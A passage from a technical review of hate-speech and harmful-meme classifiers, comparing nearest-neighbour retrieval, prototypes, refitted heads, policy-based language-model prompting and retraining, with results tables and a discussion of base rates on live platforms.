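Changing only the baseline could reverse the result. If Proskurina and colleagues had compared their prototypes only with models fine-tuned on the target dataset, as the kNN+ study did, BERT's prototypes would have scored 7 to 19 points lower in every comparison. But those models would have had many more target labels than the prototypes, so that comparison would also have been unfair.

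The encoder also matters. In the Turkish example, LaBSE mixed insults with harmless remarks. An encoder fine-tuned on hate speech, even of a different kind, has at least learned to give some weight to hostility.

The source of the stored examples probably doesn't fully explain the vote's low scores. Borrowed prototypes also come from a different dataset, yet they worked well with an encoder fine-tuned on the target. The vote used a similar combination, English comments with an XLM-R model fine-tuned on the target language, but scored only 24 to 49. One remaining difference is that the English comments are not in the target language. Another is class balance, which affects a vote but not prototypes.

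A simple test of this on Sarwar and colleagues' data would be to average the LaBSE embeddings of the flagged English comments and, separately, of the neutral ones, then give each Spanish, Italian or Turkish comment the class of the nearer average. This would use the same labels and encoder as the majority vote. If it scored well above the vote's 44.7, 48.5 and 66.0, the vote's poor results would be largely due to how it counts neighbours rather than to a lack of target labels.

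## Retraining on a few target examples: the comparison retrieval has to win

In the RA-HMD study, the retrieval vote used a database that could include thousands of target labels the classifier head was never trained on. A team with such labels could also train a model on them, so retrieval is only worth using if it works better than that training or takes far fewer resources.

### From 20 labels to 2,000

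Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, measured how much each extra label helps. They drew random samples of labelled hateful and benign tweets in five languages, using 12 sample sizes from 10 to 2,000 tweets and repeating each draw ten times. They fine-tuned a model on each sample and tested it on other tweets from the same dataset.

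The table gives macro-F1 in percent with 20, 200 and 2,000 target labels. The models in the middle column were pretrained on text in the target language and learned about hate speech only from the target labels. The last column shows XLM-T, a multilingual model that the researchers first fine-tuned on 20,000 labelled English posts.

| Language | Target labels only | English labels first |
|---|---|---|
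| Spanish | 50 / 72 / 84 | 66 / 75 / 82 |
| Portuguese | 46 / 67 / 73 | 63 / 70 / 72 |
| Hindi | 47 / 55 / 60 | 52 / 56 / 60 |
| Arabic | 48 / 66 / 72 | 52 / 66 / 70 |
| Italian | 40 / 73 / 79 | 63 / 73 / 77 |

Without English labels, going from 20 to 200 target labels adds an average of 20 points, and going from 200 to 2,000 adds only 7. Training on English adds 13 points when there are 20 target labels, but almost nothing when there are 200.

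Some of the low scores come from models that flag hardly anything. Only 12% of the Hindi tweets are hateful, so a random sample of 20 contains two or three hateful ones. A program that labeled every tweet benign would score 47, the same as the Hindi model. A retrieval database built from those 20 tweets would have just as few hateful examples.

Röttger and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the scores:

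F = β₀ + β₁ ln N

Here F is macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and N is the number of target labels. For the Spanish model without English labels, β₀ is 0.288 and β₁ is 0.079, so each doubling of N adds 0.079 × ln 2 = 0.055, or 5.5 points. With English labels first, a doubling adds 2.5 points. The real curve flattens even faster than this. The formula predicts a gain of 18 points from 20 to 200 labels and the same again from 200 to 2,000, but the Spanish model gained 22 points and then 12. (The coefficients printed for the Hindi, Arabic and Italian versions of this model don't fit their scores and may be in the wrong rows.)

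The new labels did not always help with other content in the same language. Röttger and colleagues also tested every model on Multilingual HateCheck, which has about 3,000 test cases per language and covers seven targeted groups. Among models trained first on English, the Arabic model's HateCheck score fell from 60 with 20 target labels to 31 with 2,000, while its score on its own dataset rose from 52 to 70. The Hindi model's HateCheck score fell from 57 to 33. They blame narrow data collection, since the Arabic tweets were found with keywords about hostility between Islamic sects and the Hindi ones with hashtags about Covid and Indian politics.

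The difference in base rates probably contributed too. Always answering "benign" scores 23 on HateCheck, which implies that about 70% of its cases are hateful, compared with 12% of the Hindi tweets and 23% of the Arabic ones. A vote among the same tweets would have the same bias towards "benign".

These experiments also used up to 500 labelled tweets per language for development, which the sample sizes don't include. A team with only 20 labels wouldn't have this development set.

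### Retrieval that chooses training data

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, used retrieval only to find extra training examples in a database. They then fine-tuned XLM-T in the ordinary way. The finished model classifies new posts without retrieval, so the results support retraining rather than voting.

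The database contains about 265,000 labelled posts from 14 datasets. Of the posts, 67% are in English, 17% in Turkish and 4% in German. For each labelled post in the target language, the system finds the nearest posts in other languages. It then trains on the target posts and the retrieved posts together.

The table shows how adding 2,000 retrieved posts affects macro-F1. The last column gives the average for the earlier method, which first trains on 20,000 posts from the best of three English datasets.

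| Target language | With 20 target labels | With 2,000 target labels | Average over 12 sizes | English first, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.7 → 61.7 | 66.9 → 70.2 | 59.8 → 66.4 | 65.4 |
| French | 47.3 → 53.9 | 51.8 → 53.3 | 49.7 → 54.1 | 53.9 |
| German | 45.0 → 59.1 | 73.8 → 77.8 | 60.1 → 65.4 | 64.2 |
| Hindi | 46.9 → 53.7 | 57.1 → 60.5 | 51.0 → 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Italian | 54.3 → 67.1 | 76.4 → 77.6 | 66.5 → 71.1 | 70.5 |
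| Portuguese | 48.1 → 68.6 | 72.7 → 71.7 | 61.7 → 69.6 | 68.4 |
| Spanish | 49.9 → 62.5 | 81.1 → 80.7 | 65.5 → 70.5 | 73.0 |
| Turkish | 55.4 → 70.1 | 88.5 → 87.4 | 73.6 → 79.7 | 80.3 |

With 20 target labels, the retrieved posts add 7 to 20 points. With 2,000 target labels, the effect ranges from a loss of one point to a gain of four. The researchers tried adding between 10 and 100,000 posts, and the average score usually peaked at around 2,000 retrieved posts. Adding 20,000 could lower the score sharply, as in Turkish with 2,000 target labels, where it fell from 88.5 to 77.5.

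The retrieval method averages 66.6 across all eight languages and the English-first method 66.5, so choosing posts by similarity saves a lot of training data but hardly changes accuracy. It isn't clear how much the saving depends on the similarity search, because the main results don't include a model trained on 2,000 random posts from the pool.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues also print ten target posts, each with one of its retrieved neighbours. The labels are opposite in six of the ten pairs, including all five Spanish ones. For example, a hateful Spanish tweet that tells someone to shut up is matched with an English post that says much the same but is labelled "non-hate". Copying the neighbour's label would give the wrong answer in these six pairs. Fine-tuning can apparently still benefit from such neighbours, perhaps because it also learns from the target labels and averages over thousands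 of examples.

### Learning how much to borrow

Bose, Illina and Fohr (2022), in *Transferring Knowledge via Neighborhood-Aware Optimal Transport for Low-Resource Hate Speech Detection*, also use neighbours during training, but their method learns how much each one should count. Every training batch contains equal numbers of source and target posts. The method gives each source–target pair a cost:

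cost = α · (distance between embeddings) + β · (disagreement between labels)

If the source post is not among the target post's k nearest neighbours, the pair gets the highest cost in the batch. An optimal transport algorithm then spreads a fixed amount of weight over the pairs to minimise the total cost. Training pulls the embeddings of heavily weighted pairs together and pushes the model's prediction for the source post towards the target post's label.

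Suppose a target post compares the people of Northby to snails and is labelled "hateful". Its nearest neighbour may be a source post about garden snails, but that post's benign label adds a penalty to the pair, so more of the weight goes to a source post that calls Northby people lazy.

Bose and colleagues tested this on three English datasets, with 400 target labels for training and 100 for validation. Each dataset served as the target twice, with each of the others as the source. These are the averages over the six pairs, in F1 for the hateful class:

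| Method | Target labels for training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among source posts | None | 59.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on target | 400 | 67.5 |
| kNN+ | 400 | 67.8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on source, then target | 400 | 69.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on both together | 400 | 69.7 |
| Optimal transport, all pairs | 400 | 70.3 |
| Optimal transport, neighbours only | 400 | 70.7 |

The full method beats plain fine-tuning on the target by about three points, but restricting it to neighbours accounts for only 0.4 of those points. That 0.4 could be chance, because individual results vary by one to three points between training runs.

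The vote had no target labels in its database, and its results depended heavily on the source of the labelled posts. On Ethos, a small set of YouTube and Reddit comments, it scored 77.0 with a database of about 33,000 posts that cover many targeted groups, while BERT fine-tuned on 400 Ethos comments scored 69.6. This is one of the few cases in which a vote without target labels beats training on them, although the researchers used 100 target labels to choose k. BERT fine-tuned first on the large source and then on the 400 comments scored higher still, at 79.8. With a database of tweets about women and ethnic minorities, the vote scored 49.0, which is lower than the score of about 60 from flagging every comment.

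### Unlabelled target posts

When hate against a new group appears, a team can collect posts long before anyone has labelled them. *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups* (Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such unlabelled posts help a classifier. The study used HateXplain posts about race, religion or sexual orientation, and trained a small neural network on labelled posts about one group and unlabelled posts about another.

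Their most successful method, curriculum labelling, trains a model on its own predictions. The model first learns from the labelled posts and predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. The method then adds the most confident fifth of these predictions to the training data and trains a new model from scratch. It repeats this with two-fifths, then three-fifths, and so on until it includes every post. Another method, adversarial adaptation, trains a second network to predict from a post's embedding which group the post is about, and trains the encoder to prevent this. That reduces the divergence term, ½d, in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it can't correct a difference in the definition of hate.

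Without adaptation, macro-F1 on the new group averaged 45.0. Adding machine-translated training posts and sampling the three classes equally raised it to 47.5, without using any posts about the new group. Adversarial adaptation then reached 49.6 and curriculum labelling 49.8. The paper's headline relative improvement of 10.7% includes the gains from all these steps, and only about half of it comes from the unlabelled posts.

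Even that half was mostly not specific to the new group. The model trained with curriculum labelling scored 48.8 on the third group, which was absent from its training data. Curriculum labelling can also reinforce mistakes. When trained with labels for race and unlabelled posts about religion, the model scored slightly lower than one that had no posts about religion, and it rated an explicit statement of hatred of Jews as merely "offensive".

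A few labels seem to help more than this. In Nozza's experiment, about 25 labelled Italian tweets raised macro-F1 by 22 points, although a handful of misleading phrases had made the starting score unusually low.

### A vote and a refitted head with the same labels

The comparison missing from the meme studies exists for ordinary hate-speech detection, where the training and test posts come from the same dataset. In *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, Bates and Gurevych (2023) fine-tuned a sentence encoder on 100 labelled posts and froze it. They then added labels 100 at a time, up to 1,000. At each step, they compared a logistic-regression head refitted on all the labels so far with a vote among the three nearest labelled posts, using the same encoder and labels for both.

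The table gives macro-F1 on Davidson's tweets, which have three classes: hate speech, offensive language and neither. The rows differ in how unbalanced the training sample was. The last column in each group shows results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fully fine-tuned on the same number of labels.

| Largest class in training sample | Vote, 100 labels | Head, 100 | RoBERTa, 100 | Vote, 1,000 labels | Head, 1,000 | RoBERTa, 1,000 |
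|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31.5 | 30.3 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| 80% | 55.6 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| 65% | 64.3 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 72.5 |
| 33% | 60.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 69.2 |
| Average | 53.0 | 52.4 | 50.6 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 65.8 |

With 100 labels, the vote does as well as the head and slightly better than full fine-tuning. With 1,000 labels, the head leads the vote by almost four points in three of the four rows, and full fine-tuning leads the vote by 9 to 14 points. The extra 900 labels improve the vote by only two points on average.

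The frozen encoder limits both methods. When Bates and Gurevych fine-tuned the encoder again on all 1,000 labels, the head's average rose by about seven points, from 57.6 to 65.0, whereas the choice between a vote and a head made a difference of less than three points. The meme experiments with RGCL followed a similar pattern.

The vote looks much worse on two datasets of toxic comments and insincere questions, where it often scores around half as high as the head. But the metric for these datasets is average precision, which depends on how well a classifier ranks the posts. If three neighbours vote with equal weight, a post can only get one of four scores, so thousands of posts tie. A vote weighted by similarity would probably do better.

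Bates and Gurevych had hoped to avoid retraining. Their method, LaGoNN, finds a post's nearest labelled neighbour and adds that neighbour's label and distance to the text before classifying it. They tried a version in which new labels went into the database but the classifier stayed fixed after the first 100. Its performance didn't get worse, but it "did not appear to learn anything" from the additions, so they went back to refitting the classification head at every step.

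Results on other classification tasks are similar. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020) found that logistic regression and nearest neighbours perform about equally well on normalised embeddings with one example per class, but that logistic regression is significantly better with five. The difference can nearly disappear if contrastive training has grouped the embeddings by class. In *SINCERE* (2023), a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour vote differed by less than 0.6 points on two standard photo datasets.

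Prototypes are a strong alternative when labels are very scarce. *Empowering Sentence Encoders with Prompting and Label Retrieval for Zero-shot Text Classification* (2022) compared them with a logistic-regression head using 2 to 16 texts per class, over 50 random selections. Both methods' scores varied with the texts selected, but the head's varied more. The ranking also depends on the encoder. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), prototypes and a head were the two best methods on a set of banking questions with one encoder, but prototypes fell far behind with another.

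The same paper reports that a head with default settings scored three to four points lower than one tuned on the available labels. Bates and Gurevych used the defaults for their head but chose k = 3 because it worked best during development. Their comparison may therefore understate the head's lead.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have compared a vote with a refitted head on hate speech from a new domain, using equal labels. The experiment would be simple to run:

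1. Train an encoder on a source dataset such as HarMeme, then freeze it.
2. Draw random samples of 10, 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 labelled items from the target dataset, at least ten of each size.
3. Give each sample to a vote, a refitted logistic-regression head and a pair of prototypes.
4. Fine-tune the whole model on the same sample, as a ceiling.
5. Test every system on the same target items and report AUC as well as accuracy.

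The researchers would have to choose k, the head's settings and all thresholds using only the labels in each sample, so that no method benefits from extra labels. They should also run the vote and the head on source and target labels combined. This matters most for the smallest samples. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) notes that logistic regression can't be fitted to a single example. A vote can use one, but if the database contains nothing else, every new post gets that example's label. Repeating the test with the original encoder, before any source training, would show whether that training helped.

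The 500 labelled memes used to repair Qwen-3's performance on FBHM through steering would also suit this experiment. On current evidence, the retrained head and the retrieval vote would probably perform about equally well with 50 or 100 labels, and the head would pull further ahead as labels were added. A change of domain could still favour the vote, because its decision boundary can curve.

### What retraining costs

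Mei and colleagues recommend the vote for live services because a team can extend the database without retraining. Given the reported training times, this argument is weak when the model is small.

| What the researchers trained | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Head on a frozen sentence encoder, 1,000 posts | 23 seconds | One data-centre graphics processor |
| RoBERTa, all weights, 1,000 posts | 7.4 minutes | One data-centre graphics processor |
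| One-language model, 10 to 2,000 tweets | 2 minutes on average | Ordinary processors |
| XLM-T, 10 to 2,000 tweets | 3.5 minutes on average | Ordinary processors |
| RA-HMD, second stage, 8,500 memes | About 10 minutes | One graphics card |
| RA-HMD, both stages, 8,500 memes | About 4 hours | One graphics card |

The first two times, from Bates and Gurevych, also include classifying 51,000 posts after training. The averages for tweets come from the total running times that Röttger and colleagues report for 120 models per language.

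Bates and Gurevych describe retraining as expensive partly because people have to collect and label new data, but a retrieval database needs those labels too.

Retraining has other drawbacks that these times don't reflect. If a team changes the encoder, it has to recompute every stored embedding and refit any other classifier that uses them. Refitting only the head avoids that, but it can change decisions on all kinds of posts, so the team should test the new head before release. Adding or deleting a database entry has a more local effect, which makes a database useful for urgent corrections. Still, refitting a head every night, or even after every new label, is practical.

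## Retrieving examples or written policies for a language model to judge by

A nearest-neighbour vote or a refitted head can learn a new definition of hate only from labelled examples. A large language model can also follow a written rule, so a team could describe the change in a sentence instead of labelling hundreds of posts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds text relevant to a new post and adds it to the model's prompt before the model classifies the post.

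The retrieved text can be policy passages or earlier posts similar to the new one. In principle, the language model can disregard a retrieved post that shares only a topic with the new post, which a vote among neighbours can't do. But a language model can already recognize some hate speech without retrieval, so the fair comparison is with the same model, or a stronger one, without a database.

### A policy in the prompt

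Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, present the Contextual Policy Engine, a product of their employer, Contextual AI. It works in four steps:

1. The company's safety experts write a policy that lists the protected groups and defines the kinds of attack, with examples and borderline cases.
2. A program splits the policy into passages and stores them in a searchable database.
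3. For each new post, the system retrieves the most relevant passages.
4. A language model based on Llama 3.3 answers "Within Policy" or "Out of Policy", names the rule and the target, and writes a short explanation.

If someone compares the people of Northby to snails, the search should return both the policy passage against comparing people to animals and the list of protected groups. The answer then depends on whether the list includes residents of a town.

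Willats and colleagues tested the system on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases, most of them about one of seven groups. HateCheck uses templates, so the same sentence appears with different groups in it. The harmless cases include difficult ones, such as reclaimed slurs and replies that condemn hate.

The researchers then filled the templates with three new groups: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (people who identify with animal characters). This gave 1,380 new cases, 1,062 of them attacks. They added the three groups to the policy's list and changed nothing else. The table compares the model's F1 for the hateful class with that of three widely used filters, each tested with its hate category alone and with all its categories of harmful content.

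| System | HateCheck | Three new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Policy Engine | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI, hate only | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| OpenAI, all categories | 0.925 | 0.968 |
| Llama Guard, hate only | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Llama Guard, all categories | 0.936 | 0.597 |
| Perspective, hate only | 0.851 | 0.143 |
| Perspective, all categories | 0.864 | 0.771 |
| Flagging every post | 0.815 | 0.870 |

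The policy engine adapted to the new groups without any training, but it was the only system that received the new definition. A filter whose rules don't protect Trump voters is following those rules when it allows an insult to them. As in the meme studies, only one system had information about the target domain.

OpenAI's default setting, which flags text in any of its categories, came within 0.004 of the policy engine without any edit. It made about 70 errors on the new cases, compared with the policy engine's 59. It did better on Trump voters alone, with an F1 of 0.970 against 0.947. Its other categories, such as harassment, probably cover insults to almost anyone. But it wrongly flagged 413 of the 1,165 harmless cases in the original HateCheck, while the policy engine flagged 43.

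The paper does not test the policy engine without retrieval. A team can skip the search if the whole policy is short enough to fit in the prompt. Llama Guard also takes its list of unsafe categories as part of its prompt, so Willats and colleagues could have added the three groups there. They made neither comparison, so the gain could come entirely from stating the new rule rather than from retrieval.

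The test is also easy. OpenAI's hate category is nearly perfect on HateCheck, and the new cases repeat the same sentences for each group, while real posts are messier and don't follow templates. One of the paper's authors, Bertie Vidgen, helped create HateCheck, so the company's policy may match HateCheck's definition of hate unusually well.

The published error counts contain a mistake. They add up to 2,700 hateful cases (2,529 found and 171 missed), but HateCheck has only 2,563. The reported precision, recall and accuracy all match 2,546 found and 17 missed, so the F1 of 0.988 is probably right.

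### Taking a group off the list

A platform may also want to narrow its policy. In each test, Willats and colleagues removed one of the three new groups from the list and relabelled the attacks on it as acceptable. The table shows how many of the 460 posts about the removed group the system allowed, and how many of the 354 attacks on each remaining group it still caught.

| Group removed | Posts about it allowed | Trump voters | Furries | Homeless people |
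|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 333 | 349 | 350 |
| Trump voters | 447 | | 346 | 351 |
| Furries | 456 | 306 | | 349 |
| Homeless people | 453 | 301 | 347 | |

After the edits, the system allowed at least 97% of posts about the removed group. None of the three filters offered a comparable setting through its standard interface.

However, removing furries or homeless people from the list also weakened the protection of Trump voters, who were still on it. The share of attacks on Trump voters that the system caught fell from 94% to 86% in one case and 85% in the other. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused this. A small edit to a policy can therefore change decisions about unrelated posts. Edits to a nearest-neighbour database have a more local effect.

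### Similar memes as context

SyRHM, a meme classifier from Wang and colleagues, retrieves only the descriptions of similar memes, not their labels. A vision-language model first lists what is in the new meme and describes it in a sentence. The system uses this text and the picture to find three similar memes in a database. Language models then translate the descriptions and the dataset's definition of harm into logical statements, plan a series of checks, and carry them out.

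The database needs no labels, so a team could fill it with any content. Wang and colleagues tested SyRHM on HarMeme, filling the database with memes from four datasets.

| Database | Number of memes | Accuracy on HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.9% |
| HatefulMemes | 8,500 | 68.9% |
| HarMeme | 3,013 | 70.3% |
| Harm-P | 2,938 | 70.3% |
| MultiOFF | 445 | 75.1% |

The smallest database gives the best results, and HarMeme's own memes do no better than Harm-P's. Wang and colleagues attribute the good results with MultiOFF and Harm-P to their overlap with HarMeme's political content, but HarMeme's own training memes should overlap even more.

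Most of these differences are more likely due to chance. The test set has 354 memes, so the gain from HarMeme's own memes is five extra correct answers. MultiOFF's 22 extra correct answers are harder to attribute to chance, though this is the best of four results. Retrieval can also lower accuracy. When the search used only the list of things in each meme, accuracy fell to 65.0%, the same as always answering "harmless".

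The reasoning steps helped more than the retrieved memes. This difference is visible in balanced accuracy but not in plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful memes caught and the share of harmless memes allowed, so guessing gives 50%. The vision-language model scored 54.0% when prompted directly, 69.2% with the reasoning steps but no database, and 71.8% with both the reasoning steps and memes retrieved from HarMeme.

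### Labelled posts as context

Other systems retrieve examples from labelled collections. Willats and colleagues describe one, Class-RAG, which Meta's researchers published in 2024. When the researchers reversed the labels in its database, its answers could flip, so it evidently uses those labels, unlike kNN+.

Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *RAG and Recall*, built a similar system, HS-RAG, for English, French and Arabic. Its database holds about 18,000 posts per language from a hate-speech collection, along with 1,093 Wikipedia extracts on topics such as cyberbullying. HS-RAG adds the retrieved text to Llama-3-8B's prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on the same collection of posts, so this is one of the few studies in which retrieval and training use labels from the same source.

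The table gives weighted F1 in percent.

| Language | No database | Retrieval | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.0 | 69.2 | 76.5 |
| French | 59.8 | 76.2 | 80.6 |
| Arabic | 45.3 | 89.2 | 93.9 |

Retrieval improved on the model's unaided answers in all three languages, and fine-tuning scored even higher. But the Arabic scores are misleading, because about 96% of the Arabic test posts are benign. The fine-tuned model labelled almost all the posts benign and caught no hate, so its F1 for the hateful class was 0. With retrieval, that F1 was 0.18, which is still poor.

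The test posts come from the same collection as the database, so the experiment does not test a new domain. The systems may also have been compared on different test sets. Mnassri and colleagues state that they tested on 1,000 posts per language, but they report 58.15% accuracy for French with no database, and accuracy on 1,000 posts can only be a multiple of 0.1%.

A second version, HS-MemRAG, saves time by caching its answers and reusing one when a new post is similar enough to a post it has already classified. This works like a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, except that the stored labels are the model's own predictions, so one mistake can spread to every similar post. Weighted F1 rose by two points in Arabic but fell by six in French.

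Retrieved examples can also support a trained classifier. In *EXPLAINHM++* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), large multimodal models debate whether a meme is harmful, using similar memes as evidence. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, then judges the debate. *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier version without retrieval, which reached accuracies of 87.0% on HarMeme, 90.7% on Harm-P and 75.6% on HatefulMemes. Trained on the same datasets, RGCL did about as well or better (87.0%, 89.9% and 78.8%). Lin and colleagues report that adding retrieval improves the debate, but a team would still need labels to train the judge.

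### Current models without a database

A team could also ask a strong general-purpose model without using a database. In a supplement to the MemePIVOT paper, Sharma and Patil tested four leading models from the spring of 2026 on HarMeme. Each model received the meme, its text and a one-sentence definition of harm, and answered 0 or 1. The table compares their accuracy with that of systems with access to HarMeme's training memes.

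| System | HarMeme training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | None | 61.8% |
| Always answering "harmless" | None | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 69.5% |
| SyRHM | 3,013 memes, no labels | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 78.8% |
| RA-HMD vote, encoder trained on HatefulMemes | 3,013 labelled memes | 81.7% |
| MemePIVOT | 3,013 labelled memes | 88.0% |

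Sharma and Patil conclude that trained meme classifiers still outperform the best language models. This is true of these results, but MemePIVOT learned from thousands of HarMeme labels, while the language models were given only one sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 came within three points of RA-HMD's vote without any of the 3,013 labels that the vote used, and stronger models have come out since.

The other models mostly failed by missing harmful memes. Of the 124 harmful memes, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 92, GPT-5.5 caught 39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 31. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each allowed at least 90% of the harmless ones. These figures can be calculated from the accuracy and AUC that Sharma and Patil report, because the models answered only 0 or 1, which makes AUC equal to balanced accuracy.

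This pattern suggests that the models judged harm by a different standard from HarMeme's annotators, who counted many jokes about politicians as harmful. Stating the annotators' rules more fully might therefore help more than using a better model. In the RA-HMD study, GPT-4o was about five points more accurate when it was given a word or two about the type of abuse. Nobody has yet published results for a leading 2026 model prompted with HarMeme's complete guidelines or with a few dozen of its labelled memes.

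An unaided model does better relative to retrieval on HatefulMemes, whose definition of hate is closer to the everyday one. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 71.7 for GPT-5.5 with no examples. On a balanced test set, accuracy is never lower than macro-F1, so GPT-5.5 probably did better than RA-HMD's vote, which was 69.3% accurate with 8,500 labels in its database. RA-HMD trained on those labels is still well ahead, at 82.1% accuracy.

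Xu and colleagues list a similar gap for open models. ALARM, a system that uses a 72-billion-parameter model without training it, is 75.8% accurate on HatefulMemes, while the best trained systems reach about 81%. On MAMI, the collection of misogynistic memes, ALARM (81.3%) matches a trained RA-HMD model (81.0%).

Scores on a newer set of memes are harder to interpret. For *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) collected 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and Weibo. Gemini 3 caught only 42% of the hateful ones when given the meme alone, and 60% when also given the accompanying post. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 90% accurate on the memes alone, compared with 67% for Gemini 3. But Qwen was one of three models that drafted the labels, which people then checked, so the test favours it. The gain from adding the post is more informative, since a platform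 already has that text and needs no database to supply it.

For text, an unaided model can match a trained classifier outside the classifier's own domain. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini, a small, inexpensive model from 2025, labelled 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. Its F1 for hate was 0.865, against 0.864 for TweetHate, the best of the existing classifiers by that measure. But it wrongly flagged 748 harmless texts and missed 270 hateful ones. False alarms matter more on a live platform, where hate is rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 had very low precision on a representative sample of tweets.

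### Speed, cost and gaps in the policy

Language models are much slower than a vote or a classification head. SyRHM takes about 61 seconds per meme on two consumer graphics cards, so it can process roughly 1,400 memes a day. The search takes 0.05 seconds, and translating memes into logic and planning the checks take up most of the rest. Wang and colleagues say the system is unsuitable for real-time moderation and suggest using it to review the uncertain cases that a faster filter passes on.

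A single prompt to a commercial model is quicker but becomes expensive at high volume. The models in Sharma and Patil's test used 271 to 1,384 tokens (word fragments, which companies charge by) per meme. A million memes a day would use 271 million to 1.4 billion tokens. Retrieved passages make each prompt longer, and Willats and colleagues list the added computation and delay among the limits of their system.

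Written reasons help moderators check a model's decision, but asking for them can make the decision worse. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 on HatefulMemes fell from 71.7 to 67.1 when Saha and colleagues had it reason step by step before answering. Xu and colleagues found the same effect in training, where a small model fine-tuned to give only the label was 72.2% accurate on HatefulMemes, compared with 67.0% for one fine-tuned to explain first. A team that needs explanations could ask for the label first and the reasons afterwards, although those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

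A policy-based system also depends on the policy being complete. If the list of protected groups omits the residents of a town, a model that follows it will allow posts that compare the people of Northby to snails. Willats and colleagues acknowledge that no model can make up for a missing rule, and that the search may fail to find the right passage in a long policy. They propose reviewing the system's decisions regularly and filling the gaps.

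Adding a missing rule to a written policy takes little work. One new line can cover a whole group, while a vote among retrieved examples needs enough new labelled examples to outnumber the old ones near each new post. This makes a written policy especially useful when the definition of hate changes, and less useful when the definition stays the same but people express hate in ways the model doesn't recognise. In that case, retrieved examples could supply the missing context, although SyRHM's results are weak evidence that they do.

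Neither approach removes the need for labelled posts. Willats and colleagues found the weaker protection of Trump voters only because they had 354 labelled attacks on that group to test. A platform that edits its policy without such a test set could not easily notice the same problem.

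## Evidence from live platforms and from content over time

Half of the test memes in HatefulMemes are hateful, but hateful posts are rare on a live platform, where people also keep finding new targets and insults. A classifier with good benchmark scores can perform poorly there for either reason, and the two problems need different remedies.

### One day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on a random sample of tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the final label was the majority choice.

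On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

The researchers scored each detector by its average precision, meaning precision averaged over all levels of recall. A detector that scored posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts. The table shows the results, in percent, for Perspective, which did best on HateDay in every language except German, where another model was half a point ahead.

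| Language | Existing research datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | Not available | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4 | Not available | 6.5 |

### Why rare hate means many false alarms

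The classifier that flagged every post with "lazy" had a precision of only 7% when 1% of posts were hateful. Even much better classifiers have low precision when hateful posts are this rare. One that catches 90% of hateful posts and flags 5% of benign ones would have a precision of about 95% on a balanced test set, but only 15% here, because among 10,000 posts it would flag 90 hateful ones and 495 benign ones.

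| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.2% | 3% |

To reach 90% precision when 1% of posts are hateful, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 10 of the 9,900 benign posts, about a fiftieth of the number it wrongly flags now.

Average precision also depends on the base rate. Under the bell-curve approximation used for the meme studies, a classifier with an AUC of 90% has an average precision of about 90% on a balanced test set, but only about 16% when 0.7% of posts are hateful. The low HateDay scores therefore don't prove that detectors are worse at recognising hate in ordinary traffic. Automatic removal would still be a bad idea, because the best detector didn't have both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

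Some of the weakness is real, however. Nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Detectors also did better where the groups covered by research datasets matched the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 over the 12 samples. Performance did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled posts available. The sample is small, but these results suggest that the choice of examples in a retrieval database matters more than their number.

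### Using benchmark examples as a database

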